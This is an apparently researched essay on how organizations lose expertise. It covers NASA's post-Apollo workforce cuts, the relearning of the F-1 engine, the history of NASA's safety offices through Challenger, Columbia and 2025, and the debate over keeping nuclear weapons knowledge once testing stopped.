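NASA had partly intended this. It contracted out much of the Apollo work to avoid having too many civil servants when the program ended. In February 1969, members of a House subcommittee asked why Kennedy Space Center had not built up its own workforce instead. Albert Siepert, the center's deputy director of management, answered that Apollo employment had risen quickly to 300,000 and then dropped to 153,000 in 18 months. He said that using government employees for such a short buildup would have disrupted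 the civil service. His figures are lower than Webb's, probably because Webb counted everyone working for NASA.

Support contracts gave NASA flexibility, but they led to disputes over their cost and legality. In June 1967 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, alleged that Marshall could have saved 19 percent on three support contracts by using civil servants. That October the Civil Service Commission's general counsel ruled that some similar contracts at another NASA center were illegal. When Marshall announced layoffs, its employees' union sued, arguing that NASA could not dismiss civil servants while contractors' staff did the same work. A court froze the layoffs from January to March 1968, and the dispute continued until 1978, when a judge upheld NASA's use of the contracts.

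NASA's civil service staff, including temporary employees, fell from 33,929 in 1969 to 23,779 in 1978. Contractor staff fell earlier and by larger numbers, and by fiscal 1974 only 920 prime contractor employees remained around Huntsville.

Many of those who left found other work. Kennedy's contractors tried hard to move people to jobs elsewhere, and unemployment in the surrounding county never exceeded 6.5 percent. But a new job in another state still broke up a team. Boeing's plant manager at Michoud told a reporter in 1968 that engineers could once change employers "without changing car parks", because so many aerospace companies were close together in California, but that this was now impossible. Aerojet-General moved about 50 rocket propellant chemists to water purification. At Northrop, NASA paid for "paper studies" that kept talented engineers on the payroll until new projects came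 along, though some complained of having little else to do.

### Who stayed at Marshall

On November 9, 1967, the day the first Saturn V flew successfully, Marshall's director, Wernher von Braun, learned that he would have to cut 700 posts. Federal rules required the center to dismiss its newest employees first and gave military veterans extra protection. An employee whose post was cut could "bump" someone with weaker rights and take that person's job, and one bump usually set off three or four more. Marshall's managers modeled these chains on a computer, hoping to reach their staffing targets while losing the people they considered least qualified.

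After the delay in court, 787 people had left Marshall by May 1968. Only 57 of them were dismissed that spring, and many of the others retired or transferred. No scientists or engineers were forced out, but 145 left during the four months of the layoffs, more than twice the usual number, and 113 of them were under 40. Levine suggests that the Army's nearby arsenal may have offered them jobs. The center later estimated that it had missed its planned mix of skills by 47 percent.

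The Marshall Space Flight Center could not replace its lost staff by hiring. In fiscal 1968 it replaced one in 14 of the people it lost, while NASA as a whole replaced one in two. NASA's hiring of college students fell from 925 in fiscal 1966 to fewer than 200 in fiscal 1970. By 1972 Marshall had gone through four rounds of layoffs in five years, and the average age of its staff had risen by three years.

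The layoff rules protected seniority and military service, which are imperfect measures of experience, so an older staff was not necessarily a more experienced one. In the 1970 round, seven of the German engineers who had come to the United States with von Braun after the war lost their jobs. Six had never converted to regular civil service status, and none was an American veteran. Other experienced people stayed but moved into lower positions, and some supervisors became coworkers of the people they had supervised.

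The mix of occupations also changed. Scientists and engineers rose from just under 42 percent of NASA's in-house staff in 1969 to almost 50 percent in 1978, while trades and labor fell from 13 percent to just over 6 percent. This made the workforce better qualified on paper, but at Marshall it also ended the engineers' practice of building and testing hardware in the center's own shops before handing production to industry. In December 1972 Marshall's director, Eberhard Rees, warned NASA headquarters that an agency without technical skills of its own would be unable to judge its contractors' work. In 1974 his successor, Rocco Petrone, announced that the center could no longer manufacture or check out major hardware itself.

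### The plans for after Apollo

NASA's early plans assumed growth. In 1963 the Marshall Space Flight Center expected to add 2,000 civil servants within two years. In 1965 the Apollo Applications Program, which was to reuse Apollo equipment and eventually produced the Skylab space station, raised hopes of up to 2,000 more jobs. Marshall's director, Wernher von Braun, had an office studying Moon bases and nuclear rockets and thought astronauts might fly to other planets as early as the late 1970s, but he gave less thought to what his staff would do in the next few years.

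Congress kept funding the Moon landing but cut the programs meant to follow it. In the fiscal 1968 budget, it reduced Apollo's funds by less than 2 percent, but cut Apollo Applications from $455 million to $253 million and eliminated Voyager, a planned series of robotic missions to Mars. The next year, Benson and Faherty write, Apollo received all but $14 million of the $2.04 billion requested, while Apollo Applications received $150 million of $440 million. After the first landing, Apollo's budget also fell, by nearly half in fiscal 1971, to less than $1 billion.

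In September 1969 a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew offered three programs, each leading to a Mars landing by the end of the century. The most ambitious would have put astronauts on Mars in 1983 and cost $8 billion a year by 1976. The cheapest needed slightly more than $4 billion a year. President Nixon endorsed the cheapest and dropped Mars, but NASA's budget fell to $3.3 billion, too little even for that program. The Space Shuttle was the only one of the group's proposals to win approval, in reduced form in 1972. NASA also canceled three planned Moon landings, and the last Apollo crew to visit the Moon flew in December 1972.

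Benson and Faherty think better relations with the Soviet Union were probably the biggest reason for Apollo's decline. The United States was behind when it entered the race, and winning removed much of the motive for spending more. Levine puts more weight on NASA's own shortcomings. In 1967 the agency had no formal long-range plan, so it could not justify keeping more than 30,000 civil servants.

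Webb answered this criticism in a foreword to Levine's book. He wrote that NASA's own supporters in Congress and elsewhere had constantly warned that the agency would lose the support it needed to finish Apollo if it showed any sign of commitment to a large program beyond it. He therefore put off decisions about what would follow Apollo. If Webb was right, NASA had to stay silent about its future to reach the Moon, and this silence hurt the staff who would need new work afterward.

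*Between a Rocket and a Hard Place* also defends the agency, calling its critics "unduly harsh". It argues that nobody foresaw a steep decline at the height of Saturn development, and that NASA had begun to consider alternatives before the first Apollo mission. The claim about foresight is only partly convincing, because NASA knew three years before the landing that a decline was coming, though not how steep it would be. By mid-1966 Marshall's executives were discussing what the Vietnam War would do to their budget, and that October General Electric warned NASA that the Apollo team had already begun to erode.

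Congress rejected the large plans it received from NASA and would probably have rejected another, but a search for smaller projects had some success. In late 1968, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center created an office to find new work, and the center moved into space telescopes, materials research, solar energy and coal mining. NASA headquarters considered closing Marshall in 1975 and again in 1977. William Lucas, its director at the time, believed it would have closed without this diversification. NASA did close its Electronics Research Center in Massachusetts in 1970, and the facilities went to the Department of Transportation.

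### Relearning the F-1 engine

The Saturn V's first stage had five F-1 engines, built by Rocketdyne, and 65 of them flew between 1967 and 1973. NASA then chose different engines for the Shuttle. Rocketdyne had already shrunk from 20,000 employees to 11,500 in the four years before April 1968. In the early 1990s, Rocketdyne proposed making the F-1 again, but the proposal made little progress. Day writes in *Burning thunder* that the plans still existed, but that NASA and the companies had lost knowledge as people retired or forgot, and that manufacturing methods had changed.

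In 2012 engineers at Marshall were considering large kerosene-burning engines for a new rocket. None of them had worked on one that size, so they decided to take apart an F-1 that had been in storage since Apollo. Ars Technica's *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 “moon rocket” engine back to life* (2013) reports that NASA still had all the design documents, contrary to the popular story that someone threw away the blueprints. But workers had built each engine by hand, and each had quirks that nobody had written down. The original engineers had also built, tested and changed each part until it was good enough, so the drawings recorded the final design but not the reasons for it.

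The injector was a metal plate with hundreds of holes that sprayed propellant into the engine. A worker had started drilling one hole in the wrong place, stopped, and drilled it correctly alongside, and the builders had accepted the plate for flight. A drawing shows where the hole belongs, but only someone familiar with the engine would have known that this mistake was harmless. The team also needed special tools to open the engine, but the originals had disappeared. For one awkward bolt, they scanned its shape and printed a matching metal tool in less than half a day.

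Some of the knowledge the later team lacked had never existed. Early F-1s tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant swirled and set off violent vibrations. The original engineers fixed this by trial and error, adding barriers to the injector plate, but never established whether they had found the best arrangement. The later team hoped to find out with computer models. When they fired old parts, modern instruments recorded data that the 1960s tests had not captured, according to NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center*.

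Engineers could still learn a great deal from the engines themselves. The team took a gas generator, the small rocket that drives the F-1's fuel pumps, from a museum engine and made new seals and gaskets for it. *Blast from the Past* (2013) reports that it ran for 20 seconds on January 10, 2013. Veterans of the original program advised the team. The engineers did not try to fire a whole engine, partly because the noise might have broken windows across Huntsville. No one wanted an exact copy, either. A proposed successor would have cut the number of parts in the main combustion chamber and nozzle from 5,600 to 40, making much of the old hand-welding skill unnecessary.

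The layoffs of the 1960s explain only part of what the team had to relearn. Even if Rocketdyne had kept every F-1 engineer in 1970, nearly all of them would have retired by 2012. To train their replacements, they would have needed a continuing F-1 project, and there was none after Apollo.

### The shape of the cliff

NASA's budget stopped falling at a little over $3 billion because the agency had work besides landing people on the Moon. It kept launching planetary probes and Earth satellites, and its legal existence did not depend on Apollo. The Manhattan Project had no similar protection against further cuts. But by the time Apollo 11 landed, Congress had already spent two years cutting the programs that might have employed Apollo's staff, so a plan to keep them would have needed funding well before the landing.

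The cuts were also unpredictable. Webb told a Harvard audience in 1968 that a project of this kind should expect to slow down after it speeds up, and that NASA had accepted this, but Levine described the actual slowdown as "something resembling a rout". While officials were preparing the fiscal 1970 budget, the number of posts NASA had to abolish rose from 370 to 452, then 552 and finally 1,052. Managers could not plan around a number that kept changing, and at Marshall even the rumor of another round made recruiting harder.

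By June 1969 NASA had lost only 7 percent of its permanent civil servants since July 1967, while the wider workforce that Webb counted had shrunk by 44 percent from its peak. A program that relies on contractors can therefore look stable judging by its own payroll while many of the people who built its machines are leaving.

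## NASA's safety organization, 1967–2026

NASA set up its first lasting safety organization after Apollo's budget had begun to fall. In January 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA had no central safety body at the time, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). It had briefly had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, funded by the human spaceflight program, but the office was gone from the organization charts by 1963. After that, contractors and project offices assessed their own risks in a "loose federation".

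In response to the fire, Congress required NASA to create separate safety and reliability offices at headquarters and at each center that worked on human spaceflight, and the agency's Chief Engineer became responsible for safety overall. Congress also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a committee of up to nine people, no more than four of them from NASA. The law directs the panel to review the safety studies and operations plans that NASA refers to it and to advise the agency's head, the administrator, on hazards and safety standards, but gives it no power to stop a flight.

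NASA's spending peaked in 1966, when the agency had no central safety office, and its new safety offices opened while Congress was cutting the agency's funds. Safety work therefore did not simply rise and fall with Apollo's budget. The new offices had one weakness from the start: their money came from the programs they oversaw.

### What the Challenger inquiry found

The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable spacecraft, first flew in April 1981. On January 28, 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, to investigate. *The Silent Safety Program* (1986), the chapter of its report on safety staff, begins with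 the commissioners' surprise that no witness had mentioned those staff in many hours of testimony. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended a delay because of the cold. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown did not include one.

The Chief Engineer had a staff of 20 at headquarters. One of them spent 25 percent of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10 percent.

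The field centers had many more safety staff, but often placed them under the managers whose work they checked. At Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the Shuttle's hardware. Marshall was also losing safety staff as the number of flights rose. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the Shuttle for launch. Johnson Space Center, which managed the Shuttle program, had plenty of safety engineers but lacked people who knew Marshall's hardware.

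A quality office is supposed to look for patterns across flights, but nobody did this for the O-rings. The type of joint that failed on Challenger showed O-ring damage on only one of the Shuttle's first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the commission that his staff had the data, and that it "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles it properly.

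Bunn's remark partly reflects hindsight. Excluding the final flight, at least eight of the 15 flights from the tenth onward had damage. If nine damaged flights were distributed at random among the first 24, there would be about a 5 percent chance of finding no more than one in the first nine. The count alone was a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove that anything had changed.

A second pattern, the link between O-ring damage and leak-test pressure, should have settled the matter. Technicians tested the joints for leaks under pressure, and NASA had raised that pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, giving hot gas a path to them. In a separate set of joints, at the boosters' nozzles, damage closely followed the test pressure. Nobody in the safety offices connected the damage to the test pressure.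 In 1985 managers even told Jesse Moore, who ran spaceflight at headquarters, that the higher pressure would reduce the damage.

NASA's records also understated the danger. Since 1982 the agency had classified the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. But most problem reports at Marshall and Thiokol listed it as having a backup, and the tracking system still contained this mistake five weeks after the accident. Marshall had placed a formal constraint on six launches because of damage to a nozzle joint, but did not tell the program's managers at Johnson or headquarters, although the rules required it to.

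The commission concluded that an effective safety organization could have prevented the accident. The House Committee on Science and Technology, in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), agreed that NASA's safety programs were "grossly inadequate", but thought the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol. Every level of Shuttle management had received information about the joint, including in a detailed briefing at headquarters, but nobody had suggested grounding the fleet.

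If the committee was right, more safety engineers would have made little difference without the authority to make managers act on their findings. But the committee also criticized the safety staff for failing to challenge the engineers' explanation of the damage and for not giving senior managers an independent view. Someone outside the project with a well-informed objection might have changed some minds, even without formal power to stop the launch.

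### Apollo's end and the "operational" Shuttle

NASA's safety organization had weakened by 1986, but the end of Apollo does not seem to be the main reason. The Rogers Commission wrote that an extensive safety program existed "during and after the lunar program" and became ineffective at some point between then and the accident. It tied the later cuts to NASA's 1982 decision, after four test flights, to declare the Shuttle operational, meaning ready for routine use. Several safety offices then lost staff or duties. Marshall's shrank through attrition, and headquarters went through several reorganizations and transfers. The commission thought the apparent reason was a belief that routine flights would need less safety work, though in practice more flights produced more faults to track.

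A change in the reporting rules supports this explanation. Until March 1983, project offices at the centers had to report all problems and trends involving flight-critical hardware to the program's managers at Johnson. The program then dropped most of this requirement, including reports of flight safety problems. Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance, had proposed the change. He said after the accident that he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive in the operational phase.

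The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) quotes Richard Truly, who ran NASA's spaceflight office when flights resumed in 1988, as doubting that the label had "fooled anybody within the program". But Raines's explanation suggests that it still affected decisions.

The end of Apollo may still have contributed to the loss of safety staff. The commission's chapter gives no yearly counts of them, so the layoffs at Marshall between 1968 and 1972 could already have reduced their number. The Columbia board also blames budget shortages for the cuts in safety staff before Challenger, which fits the commission's explanation because managers who are short of money look for posts that seem unnecessary. The shortage of money had also affected the Shuttle program earlier. To win approval for the Shuttle in 1972, NASA accepted compromises in its design and encouraged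 unrealistic expectations of routine flight, which it then tried to meet.

NASA had two panels that might have caught the problem with the joint. One was the Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel, which NASA created in April 1974 to identify hazards to crews and advise the program's managers. Its 14 members, ten of them from Johnson, included engineers, project managers and astronauts. The panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA intended it to work only during design, development and flight testing, but it stopped functioning in 1980, before the Shuttle's first flight. When its first chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with a subpanel that took over neither its members nor its duties. The commission thought the panel might have identified the kinds of problems that destroyed Challenger.

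The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had no end date because it was established by statute. It began reviewing the Shuttle in 1971 and was still doing so in 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the panel told NASA in 1985 that the Shuttle was not operational and that the agency should stop treating it as if it were. But the panel never examined the booster joint in detail. By 1974 it had decided to look broadly at programs and their management, and its nine members could not inspect every part of the Shuttle. The statute protected the panel's right to criticize NASA, but the panel could not replace people who worked with the hardware every day.

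### Who paid for the rebuilt safety offices

NASA rebuilt its safety organization during the 32 months before the Shuttle flew again. In July 1986 the administrator, James Fletcher, created a headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality assurance, whose head reported directly to him. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the results several times over the next 14 years. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) records that NASA hired or assigned more safety staff, set up a confidential system for reporting hazards, and had each field center's safety director report to the center's director instead of its engineers.

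The way NASA funded safety changed much less. For fiscal 1990 it planned to spend over $500 million on safety and quality, most of it on contractors' checks of their own products. The field centers' safety offices had about $124 million, or 1 percent of NASA's research and development budget. GAO calculated in *Space Program Safety* (1990) that over 90 percent of this money came from the projects the offices oversaw and from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. The new headquarters safety office provided only $1.1 million of the Marshall safety office's $13.4 million and earmarked it for specific tasks.

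GAO found no case in which this arrangement had made safety work less effective, but officials at Johnson described a case that came close. The space station project had underfunded its safety work and turned down a request for more money. The safety staff then used money from another office to run what they called a minimal program. Johnson's safety director warned in 1989 that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity". He said the arrangement was the same as before Challenger. Safety managers at Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland disagreed. They had never had trouble getting funds, and thought project managers should pay for safety because they were responsible for it.

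GAO recommended giving the headquarters safety office control of safety funding. NASA refused, arguing that project managers might feel less responsible for safety if someone else paid for it, that competing for funds made safety offices justify their priorities, and that central control would require a much larger staff. GAO answered the first objection by saying that managers should fund their project's own safety work but not the independent checks on it. It also doubted that distributing $124 million would take many people. GAO had the better argument, although even an independently funded office would have depended on the administrator's support in a budget crisis.

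In its 1990 review, GAO thought that NASA's new safety structure appeared adequate but that the funding could undermine it. The Columbia board later cited the review as concluding that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", but in the review that sentence describes the Rogers Commission's conclusion about 1986.

### The cuts of the 1990s

In early 1991, less than three years after the Shuttle returned to flight, NASA set a goal of cutting its costs by 3 to 5 percent a year for five years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributes this goal to a perception that NASA had overreacted to Challenger and built a bloated safety program with too many layers of inspection. The support for safety spending that followed the Challenger accident faded within five years, even though the Shuttle was still flying.

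Pressure on NASA's overall budget made matters worse. The end of the Cold War had removed the strongest political reason for human spaceflight, and NASA was trying to build a space station without a larger budget. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that cost overruns on the station had to come out of the human spaceflight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large program. The Shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power over the decade.

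In March 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended putting operations under one company and reducing the safety organization "without reducing safety". In May the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel objected that the assumption of maturity "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". In August José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton to defend the practice of having NASA and contractor teams check each other's work. NASA followed Kraft's advice. The claim that the Shuttle was mature became a reason to have fewer people check it, as the "operational" label of 1982 had.

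In 1996 United Space Alliance, a company owned by Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, took over much of the Shuttle's operation. NASA cut mandatory government inspections by more than half and moved from direct oversight toward reviewing the contractor's performance data. It also returned management of the program from headquarters to Johnson, reversing a post-Challenger reform. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, called the transfer a safety issue and resigned. He came back in 2002 as NASA's head of safety.

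GAO's 1996 review, whose fieldwork ended just before these changes, shows that the reforms were still working in 1995. That year, hot gas left small singe marks on an O-ring in a different booster joint on two flights in a row. NASA stopped launching until it had understood and fixed the problem, and held weekly press meetings in the meantime. Managers at every level knew about the problem, and the safety organization made its own assessment. About 90 percent of the 39 Shuttle managers and safety officials GAO surveyed said the culture strongly encouraged NASA employees to raise safety concerns.

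In a survey, just over 60 percent of managers thought NASA strongly favored safety over reducing costs. Managers may flatter their own organization, so NASA's handling of the singed O-ring is better evidence of its priorities. But 76 percent of the managers also said NASA should carry out fewer quality inspections and reviews. The pressure to cut inspections therefore came partly from people responsible for safety, some of whom presumably thought that a number of the checks added little.

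The Columbia board's figures for the whole Shuttle workforce show how far the cuts went:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1995 | 1999 | 2002 | Change, 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants at Johnson | 1,330 | 1,248 | 800 | 738 | −45% |
| Civil servants at Kennedy | 1,373 | 1,018 | 613 | 615 | −55% |
| Civil servants at Marshall | 874 | 576 | 328 | 337 | −61% |
| Civil servants at headquarters | 120 | 62 | 10 | 12 | −90% |
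| All civil servants | 3,781 | 2,959 | 1,777 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 22,387 | 16,291 | 15,744 | −40% |

After Apollo, contractors lost a much larger share of their staff than NASA did. In the 1990s NASA's staff shrank faster than the contractors', so fewer civil servants remained to oversee the contractors as NASA gave them more responsibility. The table counts everyone who worked on the Shuttle, without separating out safety staff. One of the larger cuts followed an internal review in 1994 and 1995, which concluded that NASA could remove 5,900 more people without compromising safety. The board describes the 5,900 as just under 13 percent of the workforce, but by its own table they were 23 percent of the 1995 total.

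By the end of the decade NASA's managers agreed that the cuts had gone too far. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2000) reports that staff were giving up leave, missing training courses and seeking help for stress more often. The Office of Space Flight, which included the Shuttle program, had more than twice as many workers over 60 as under 30. New engineers could take two years or more to train, and the staff who would train them were already overworked.

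NASA stopped the cuts in December 1999. It planned to add 95 full-time posts in fiscal 2000 and asked for another 278 the following year, which together would have replaced about a third of the posts lost since 1995. But by the board's count, the number of civil servants in the Shuttle program rose only from 1,777 in 1999 to 1,786 in 2000, and had fallen to 1,718 by 2002.

The Shuttle flew 87 missions in a row without a major accident after Challenger. This made the cuts look harmless, but it was weak evidence that the Shuttle needed fewer people to check it. In 1995 a study by a NASA contractor put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 145 per launch, which would make the chance of 87 successes in a row (144/145)^87, or 55 percent. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had estimated the Shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 percent. At 98 percent,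 the chance of the same run was 17 percent.

### Safety staff at the time of the Columbia accident

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the Shuttle Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a strong safety organization but did not. The Shuttle program's manager, who was responsible for its overall safety, had only one person on his safety staff. Programs bought safety services from the centers' safety offices, so the amount of checking depended partly on how much each program could pay. The head of the safety office at headquarters signed the certificate that a Shuttle was ready to fly, but that office could not carry out detailed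 analyses independently.

Some staff held several safety posts at once, and one person held at least three. A division chief at Johnson represented the center, the Shuttle program and the headquarters safety office, and organized a prelaunch review that partly covered his own activities. The board thought that these multiple job titles disguised how understaffed the organization was. An organization chart could therefore show every safety function in place even when too few people were available to perform them.

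The board considered safety practices on the shop floor effective but was more critical of the analysis of how the whole system might fail. As of 2001, the Shuttle program no longer required Boeing, which analyzed hazards for United Space Alliance, to examine how hazards in different parts of the Shuttle might combine. NASA still had no systematic way to identify trends 17 years after the Rogers Commission criticized it for missing one. Routine safety assurance had survived better than the work of identifying new ways the Shuttle could fail, which is closer to safety research.

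A lack of staff does not fully explain the accident, because engineers at several centers noticed the foam strike and began studying it without being asked. They requested pictures of the wing from military cameras. Managers refused, partly because the request had not gone through the proper channels, and asked the engineers to show that the pictures were mandatory. The engineers knew enough to recognize a possible danger but could not make managers investigate it. The board judged the cuts of the 1990s most harshly, writing that "when pressed for cost reduction, NASA attacked its own safety system".

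### How the Navy kept its safety programs

The board compared NASA with two long-lasting US Navy safety programs, SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors. Like NASA's 1967 reforms, SUBSAFE followed a fatal accident. The Navy started it two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, and required each submarine to pass a new certification before it could again dive and maneuver without restrictions. Forty years later, the board found SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures". Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's ship reactors from research to disposal, had by then accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

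Both programs give control over technical requirements, and the funding for it, to people who are not responsible for cost and schedule. A submarine program manager cannot relax a safety requirement without approval from both the organization that owns the requirement and the one that checks compliance. At NASA, the Shuttle program manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule.

Naval Reactors also takes more care than NASA to preserve knowledge. Its director serves for at least eight years, and it records the reason for every technical requirement. Engineers later found that kind of information missing from the drawings of the F-1 rocket engine. The board noted that NASA did not use its own past accidents to train new engineers or future managers, whereas Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident since 1996.

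The comparison is limited because the board chose these programs for their success. The Navy has also operated nuclear submarines continuously since the 1950s, so its need for safety staff was never in doubt. But NASA also had people to protect in every year from 1981 to 2003, and that continuing need was not enough to keep its safety organization strong when the managers who controlled the money could decide how much safety checking to fund.

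### Staff losses in 2025

NASA lost about a fifth of its civil servants in 2025, fourteen years after the last Shuttle flight. After Apollo, its workforce fell by 30 percent over nine years, from 1969 to 1978. The main cause in 2025 was a political effort to shrink the agency. According to The Debrief's *We're Going to See An Astronaut Death*, the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's budget by a quarter, to $18.8 billion. Senate investigators said officials were imposing the cuts before Congress had approved them, and were dismantling the safety culture NASA had developed after Challenger and Columbia. They also warned that engineers had become afraid to speak up.

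These allegations are serious, but they concern the agency's culture, not the number of safety staff who left. If safety engineers left at the same rate as everyone else and independently of one another, a team of five had about a one-in-three chance of losing no one that year. NASA had a plan to rebuild its workforce in 2026. If new engineers still need at least two years of training, those who joined that year will not be fully trained before 2028.

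## Keeping weapons knowledge after nuclear testing stopped, 1992–2026

Nuclear weapons designers said their training took up to ten years, compared with two or more for a new Shuttle engineer in the 1990s. Designers spent much of their training predicting what a test explosion would do and then seeing the result. The United States stopped testing in 1992 but kept its aging weapons, which still had to be certified as safe and reliable. Unlike a program that has closed, the weapons laboratories therefore still had work and money, but their staff could no longer learn by checking predictions against test explosions.

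The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a long enough interruption could make weapons knowledge disappear. Their article first appeared in 1995, when the nuclear powers had just committed to negotiating a ban on all tests, and was reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996).

### Why the knowledge might disappear

MacKenzie and Spinardi questioned the usual view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They agreed that explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, equations or computer files, is close to permanent once enough copies exist. But tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice, so it can die out if nobody is learning it. Recovering it would then be no easier, in principle, than acquiring it the first time. They suggested that after two generations without design or production, people who wanted the weapons again might in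 effect have to reinvent them, even with the original drawings.

The early history of Los Alamos shows that building the bomb took much more than the physicists' explicit knowledge. They understood the basic idea by early 1943, and the first plan for the laboratory called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Summarizing their argument in The Independent, the two sociologists recall that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. Most of the work the physicists had underestimated was engineering.

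Nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories described their work to the sociologists. By the late 1980s they were designing weapons with computer models of 100,000 to a million lines of code. They said the models still left out major pieces of physics, and that a prediction was "pretty good" if the explosion's energy came within 25 percent of it. Designers had to judge which parts of a model to trust, and how age, temperature or a change in manufacturing would affect a weapon. One designer had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic".

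New designers learned by working beside senior ones, who reviewed everything they proposed. A newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Estimates of how many good designers the country had in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

The plants that made the weapons relied on the same few people. Parts got nicked and scratched during manufacture, and discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much. The plants sent reports to the designers, who decided whether the damage mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. The engineers who took apart NASA's F-1 engine faced a similar problem with its misdrilled injector, but had few of the original builders to ask.

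### Countries that had to solve the problems again

If drawings and descriptions were enough, the countries that built bombs after the United States should have done so faster. None of the well-documented programs did:

| Country | Program began | First test | Years taken | Personal contact with an earlier team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
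| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its leader, Yuli Khariton, said his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British who had worked at Los Alamos during the war wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. In 1944 Britain planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. American officials said Pakistan later took several years to master a weapon for which China had supplied a proven design.

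The table is weaker evidence than it looks. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that each country had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and that the time it took also depended on money and urgency. They also concede that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which is hard to explain if the skill existed only where people had practiced it. Livermore's early failures don't show that Los Alamos's documents were inadequate, because Livermore had deliberately chosen new designs over proven ones. It had access to the documents from its founding in 1952, but its first two tests failed and it had no success until 1955.

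### Concessions and replies

Many of the designers opposed a test ban, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the importance of judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi answered that the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their models. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that most of their interviewees had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons, in which small changes matter more than in simple ones.

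They gave three reasons not to overstate their conclusion. People would know that the bomb was possible, so they would keep trying to build one. Some of the skills would survive in other fields, such as civilian nuclear power. And nobody could rule out an easier route to a crude weapon.

In a secret experiment in the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists, chosen because they lacked knowledge of nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus, the laboratory wanted to find out whether they could produce a credible design, and they did. This is good evidence that people can design a weapon largely from explicit knowledge. It is weaker evidence about manufacturing, where most of the national programs had their difficulties, because the physicists did not have to build anything.

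Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who has worked at Los Alamos, described tacit knowledge as something people keep rebuilding through their interactions, and questioned the view that it is a stock that drains away. If he is right, a laboratory can still produce competent people after the last veteran of testing has left, provided it gives them real problems and colleagues who will argue with them, though their skills may not match those of their predecessors. MacKenzie and Spinardi had allowed for something similar when they wrote that it is hard to tell whether people have recovered a lost skill or created a new one.

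The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork at Livermore, was more pessimistic about training weapons designers without nuclear tests. One designer told him that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over the reaction to theirs. A young designer whose proposal was tested then saw whether the prediction was right. Without tests, senior colleagues can still criticize a proposal, but no result can show who is wrong. Gusterson wrote of diminishing returns in training three generations of weapons scientists.

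Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, alongside dismantling the institutions and supplies of material that support the work. After 1992 the United States tried to do the reverse by keeping the institutions while giving up the tests.

### What happened when testing stopped in 1958

The United States had stopped testing once before, in a voluntary moratorium from 1958 to 1961. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that confidence in computer models grew during it, especially as some senior people left toward the end. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left".

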